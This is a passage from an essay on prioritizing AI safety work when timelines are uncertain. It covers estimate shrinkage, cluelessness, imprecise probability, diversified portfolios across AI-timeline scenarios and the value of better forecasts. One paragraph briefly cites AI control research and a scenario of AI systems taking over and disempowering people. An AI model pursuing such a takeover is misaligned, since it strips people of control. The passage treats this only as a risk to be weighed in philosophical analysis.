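Independent evidence is the best remedy. If four separate methods all gave 3,600 lives, the error would halve to 1,800 and the adjusted value would rise from 560 to about 720 lives, even with the narrow prior. The adjustment matters less for comparisons within AI safety. If the evidence for research and for teaching is equally weak and the prior is the same, both estimates shrink but stay in the same order.

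A related mistake comes from choosing the best of many estimates. Suppose ten projects would each save 1,000 lives, but the estimates have a standard error of 500. The highest estimate will average about 1,770, so whoever picks that project will usually be disappointed. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons have the same problem, so leaving out the numbers doesn't avoid it.

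### Consequences that may have no probability

Karnofsky's method still produces a single number. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that such a number always exists.

Any action has countless unpredictable effects. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone helping an old lady across the road. The delay changes who meets whom, and eventually which children are born, so helping could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past could do so just as easily. Greaves argues that such possibilities cancel out in the expected value, and calls this simple cluelessness.

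In complex cluelessness, there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children, which affects the size of future populations. There are arguments that a larger population would be good and others that it would be bad, and the effect on population could matter more than the direct benefit. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no good reason to assume that they cancel out.

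AI safety work has this problem too. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, discusses research on controlling AI systems, which could prevent a takeover but could also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. In his example, the work's effect on the probability of a future ruled by AI systems that have disempowered people is anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points. He says he made these numbers up, because nobody has grounds for more precise ones.

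Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions instead of one, an approach called imprecise probability. Someone might accept every value from 15% to 80% for the chance that automation leads to an explosion, without treating any of them as the best guess. Each function gives its own expected value for an option, so the option has many expected values.

Mogensen defends a rule for such cases called maximality, under which we should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. Suppose s could be anywhere from minus 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100,000, where a negative value means that the work increases the risk. With the middle distribution, the ten researchers' work is worth between −1,810 and 3,620 lives compared with not doing it. Neither doing the work nor leaving it undone is better under every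 function, so maximality permits both.

This doesn't make the two choices equally good. If they were equal, a bonus of one extra life would make the work the better choice. But with the bonus, the range is −1,809 to 3,621, which still includes zero, so the choices remain unranked.

Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. If V is the only unknown, research is worth 1,810 to 378,000 lives and teaching 700 to 146,000. These ranges overlap, but research is worth 2.6 times as much as teaching at every value of V, so it is better. If the set also contains all three date distributions, maximality doesn't rank the two options, because research is better under two of the distributions and worse under the long one.

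### Replies to the cluelessness argument

Greaves is not sure how deep the problem is. Choosing a degree, taking a job or having children involves the same conflict of reasons, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. DiGiovanni answers that people have a record of success in everyday situations and understand them much better than they understand how to shape the distant future, where they have no such record.

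Greaves and MacAskill, in a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, accept some imprecision but think it has limits. They don't believe a reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. At that rate, $3 million would save 30 lives. If they are right, s can't be low enough to make the ten researchers' work worthless, let alone harmful. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could backfire. The dispute is partly about facts, so evidence on whether past safety work sped up AI development would be relevant to it.

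In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish choosing the best action from using a sensible procedure to choose, and argue that clueless people can still do the second by following simple rules of thumb. DiGiovanni replies in *Cluelessness* (2026) that someone who uses a rule because of its consequences needs a reason to think it leads to good ones. But DiGiovanni accepts that honesty, compassion and other values can guide people even when total consequences can't.

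The consequences of waiting are just as uncertain as those of acting. *4. Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness* considers someone who saves money until the situation is clearer. Other donors might copy the decision and fail to fund something urgent. Even private research could lead the researcher to a worse project later. So if cluelessness rules out a preference for acting, it still doesn't support Hanson's case for delay, because it rules out a preference for waiting too.

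The argument is strongest against estimates that depend on the distant future, such as the high V of 836 billion lives. Someone who counts only people alive now can leave out effects on the distant future. They still have to judge whether the work raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, but researchers can at least look for evidence about that.

### Three ways to decide regardless

People have to choose something even if the theory doesn't rank their options. They can make a best guess for every input and maximise expected value, or they can look for a plan that does acceptably no matter when the explosion starts. The table compares these approaches for the ten researchers and includes a plan in which five do research and five teach.

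| Plan | Lives saved if the start is by 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 | Expected value, middle distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All do research | 16,000 | 7,600 | 800 | 3,620 |
| Five do research, five teach | 8,800 | 5,000 | 4,400 | 2,510 |
| All teach | 1,600 | 2,400 | 8,000 | 1,400 |

The mixed plan saves at least 4,400 lives no matter when an explosion starts, compared with 800 for research alone. But choosing it gives up about 30% of the expected value. It is a good choice for someone who has no confidence in the date distributions, but not for someone who trusts the middle distribution.

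For a whole field, diversifying can also maximize expected value, because returns diminish. Suppose the field now divides its effort equally between research and teaching, an extra unit of each has the value in the earlier table, and returns are logarithmic. The best share for research is then 3,620/(3,620 + 1,400), or 72%. It is 86% under the short distribution and 47% under the long one, so dividing the work is best under every distribution.

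Ord draws a similar conclusion in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He recommends a portfolio of specialists, in which someone prepares for each plausible date but nobody has to prepare for all of them. People who can achieve something now should keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up. This suits people's skills better than asking every researcher to divide their time between dates. But it only works if someone checks that the specialists don't all choose the same date.

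Ord's book example shows why slow projects belong in the portfolio. The book has a one in five chance of arriving too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value. In the interview he adds that even a loss of half is easy to outweigh if a project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good. How much better a slow project must be depends on when full automation is expected. If full automation makes a project worthless, one that pays off at the end of 2030 keeps 25% of its expected value under the short distribution, 60% under the middle one and 90% under the long one. To match a project that pays off immediately, it would need to do 4, 1.7 or 1.1 times as much good, respectively, if completed in time.

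Ord warns against choosing a plan to avoid regret. Someone whose book appears too late may feel foolish even if writing it was the right decision. He also warns governments against using uncertainty to justify assuming whichever date suits them. If experts disagree about whether a volcano will erupt within one year or ten, the town below needs an evacuation plan now and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava.

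A planner who prepares only for the most likely period makes a similar mistake. Forethought gives Kokotajlo's probabilities for when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks: 28% during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The next term is the most likely, but planning only for that term leaves out 65% of the probability.

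### What better forecasts are worth

A better forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose the ten researchers could learn which period the explosion will start in. They would teach if it starts after 2040 and do research otherwise. Under the middle distribution, the expected value of their work would rise from 3,620 to 4,340 lives, a gain of 20%. The gain would be only 3% under the short distribution, because they would nearly always do research anyway, and 65% under the long distribution, because teaching and research are so close in expected value.

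No forecaster can offer that much. A more realistic question is which of the three distributions is right. If all three are equally likely, the researchers do research and expect to save about 3,640 lives. Knowing which is right would change their choice only under the long distribution, where they would switch to teaching, and would raise the expected number of lives saved by 67, or 2%. That gain is worth about nine weeks of one researcher's time.

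Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, finds a similar pattern for a funder. He used the model he had built with Corlouer to compare a forecast with a median of 2027 and one with a median of 2039. A funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and switches to near certainty in the earlier one gains about 40% by changing the spending schedule. Correcting the opposite mistake gains about 20%. (Elsewhere in the essay, Cook writes that people wrongly confident of early dates have the most to gain, particularly if the problem is hard, so the order of the two figures is less secure than their size.)

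Correcting the funder's confidence in one of the forecasts gains almost nothing if the change is less than 10 percentage points, and even a move from 40% to 60% gains very little. Cook based these results on guesses about the model's inputs and expected the gains to be smaller in a version that allows for uncertainty about those inputs.

Anyone who is nearly certain of a date should therefore test that view, especially before giving up a degree or spending most of a budget. Someone with a wide distribution over dates gains little from refining it, and would usually learn more by studying how much a project reduces the risk. For the choice between safety work and bed nets, s matters far more than the date.

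### A checklist of errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Using an average date | The calculation contains one year instead of several probabilities. In some models the average wait is infinite. |
| Mixing different events | An average combines forecasts of automated AI research with forecasts of AI that can do every office job. |
| Counting "never" as a late date | Everything left over after 2040 has a positive leverage. |
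| Counting the danger twice | Early dates get a bonus for being risky, although q is already higher for them. |
| Hiding a lopsided input | The result changes many times over when the average of an input replaces its middle value. |
| Picking the luckiest estimate | The winning project is also the one with the weakest evidence. |
| Comparing ranges instead of cases | Two options look too uncertain to rank, but one wins under every set of inputs. |
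| Treating waiting as safe | The plan to wait has no estimate of its own, or its value is zero by assumption. |
| Trusting a fragile ranking | The order of two options reverses when one input changes by less than its likely error. |
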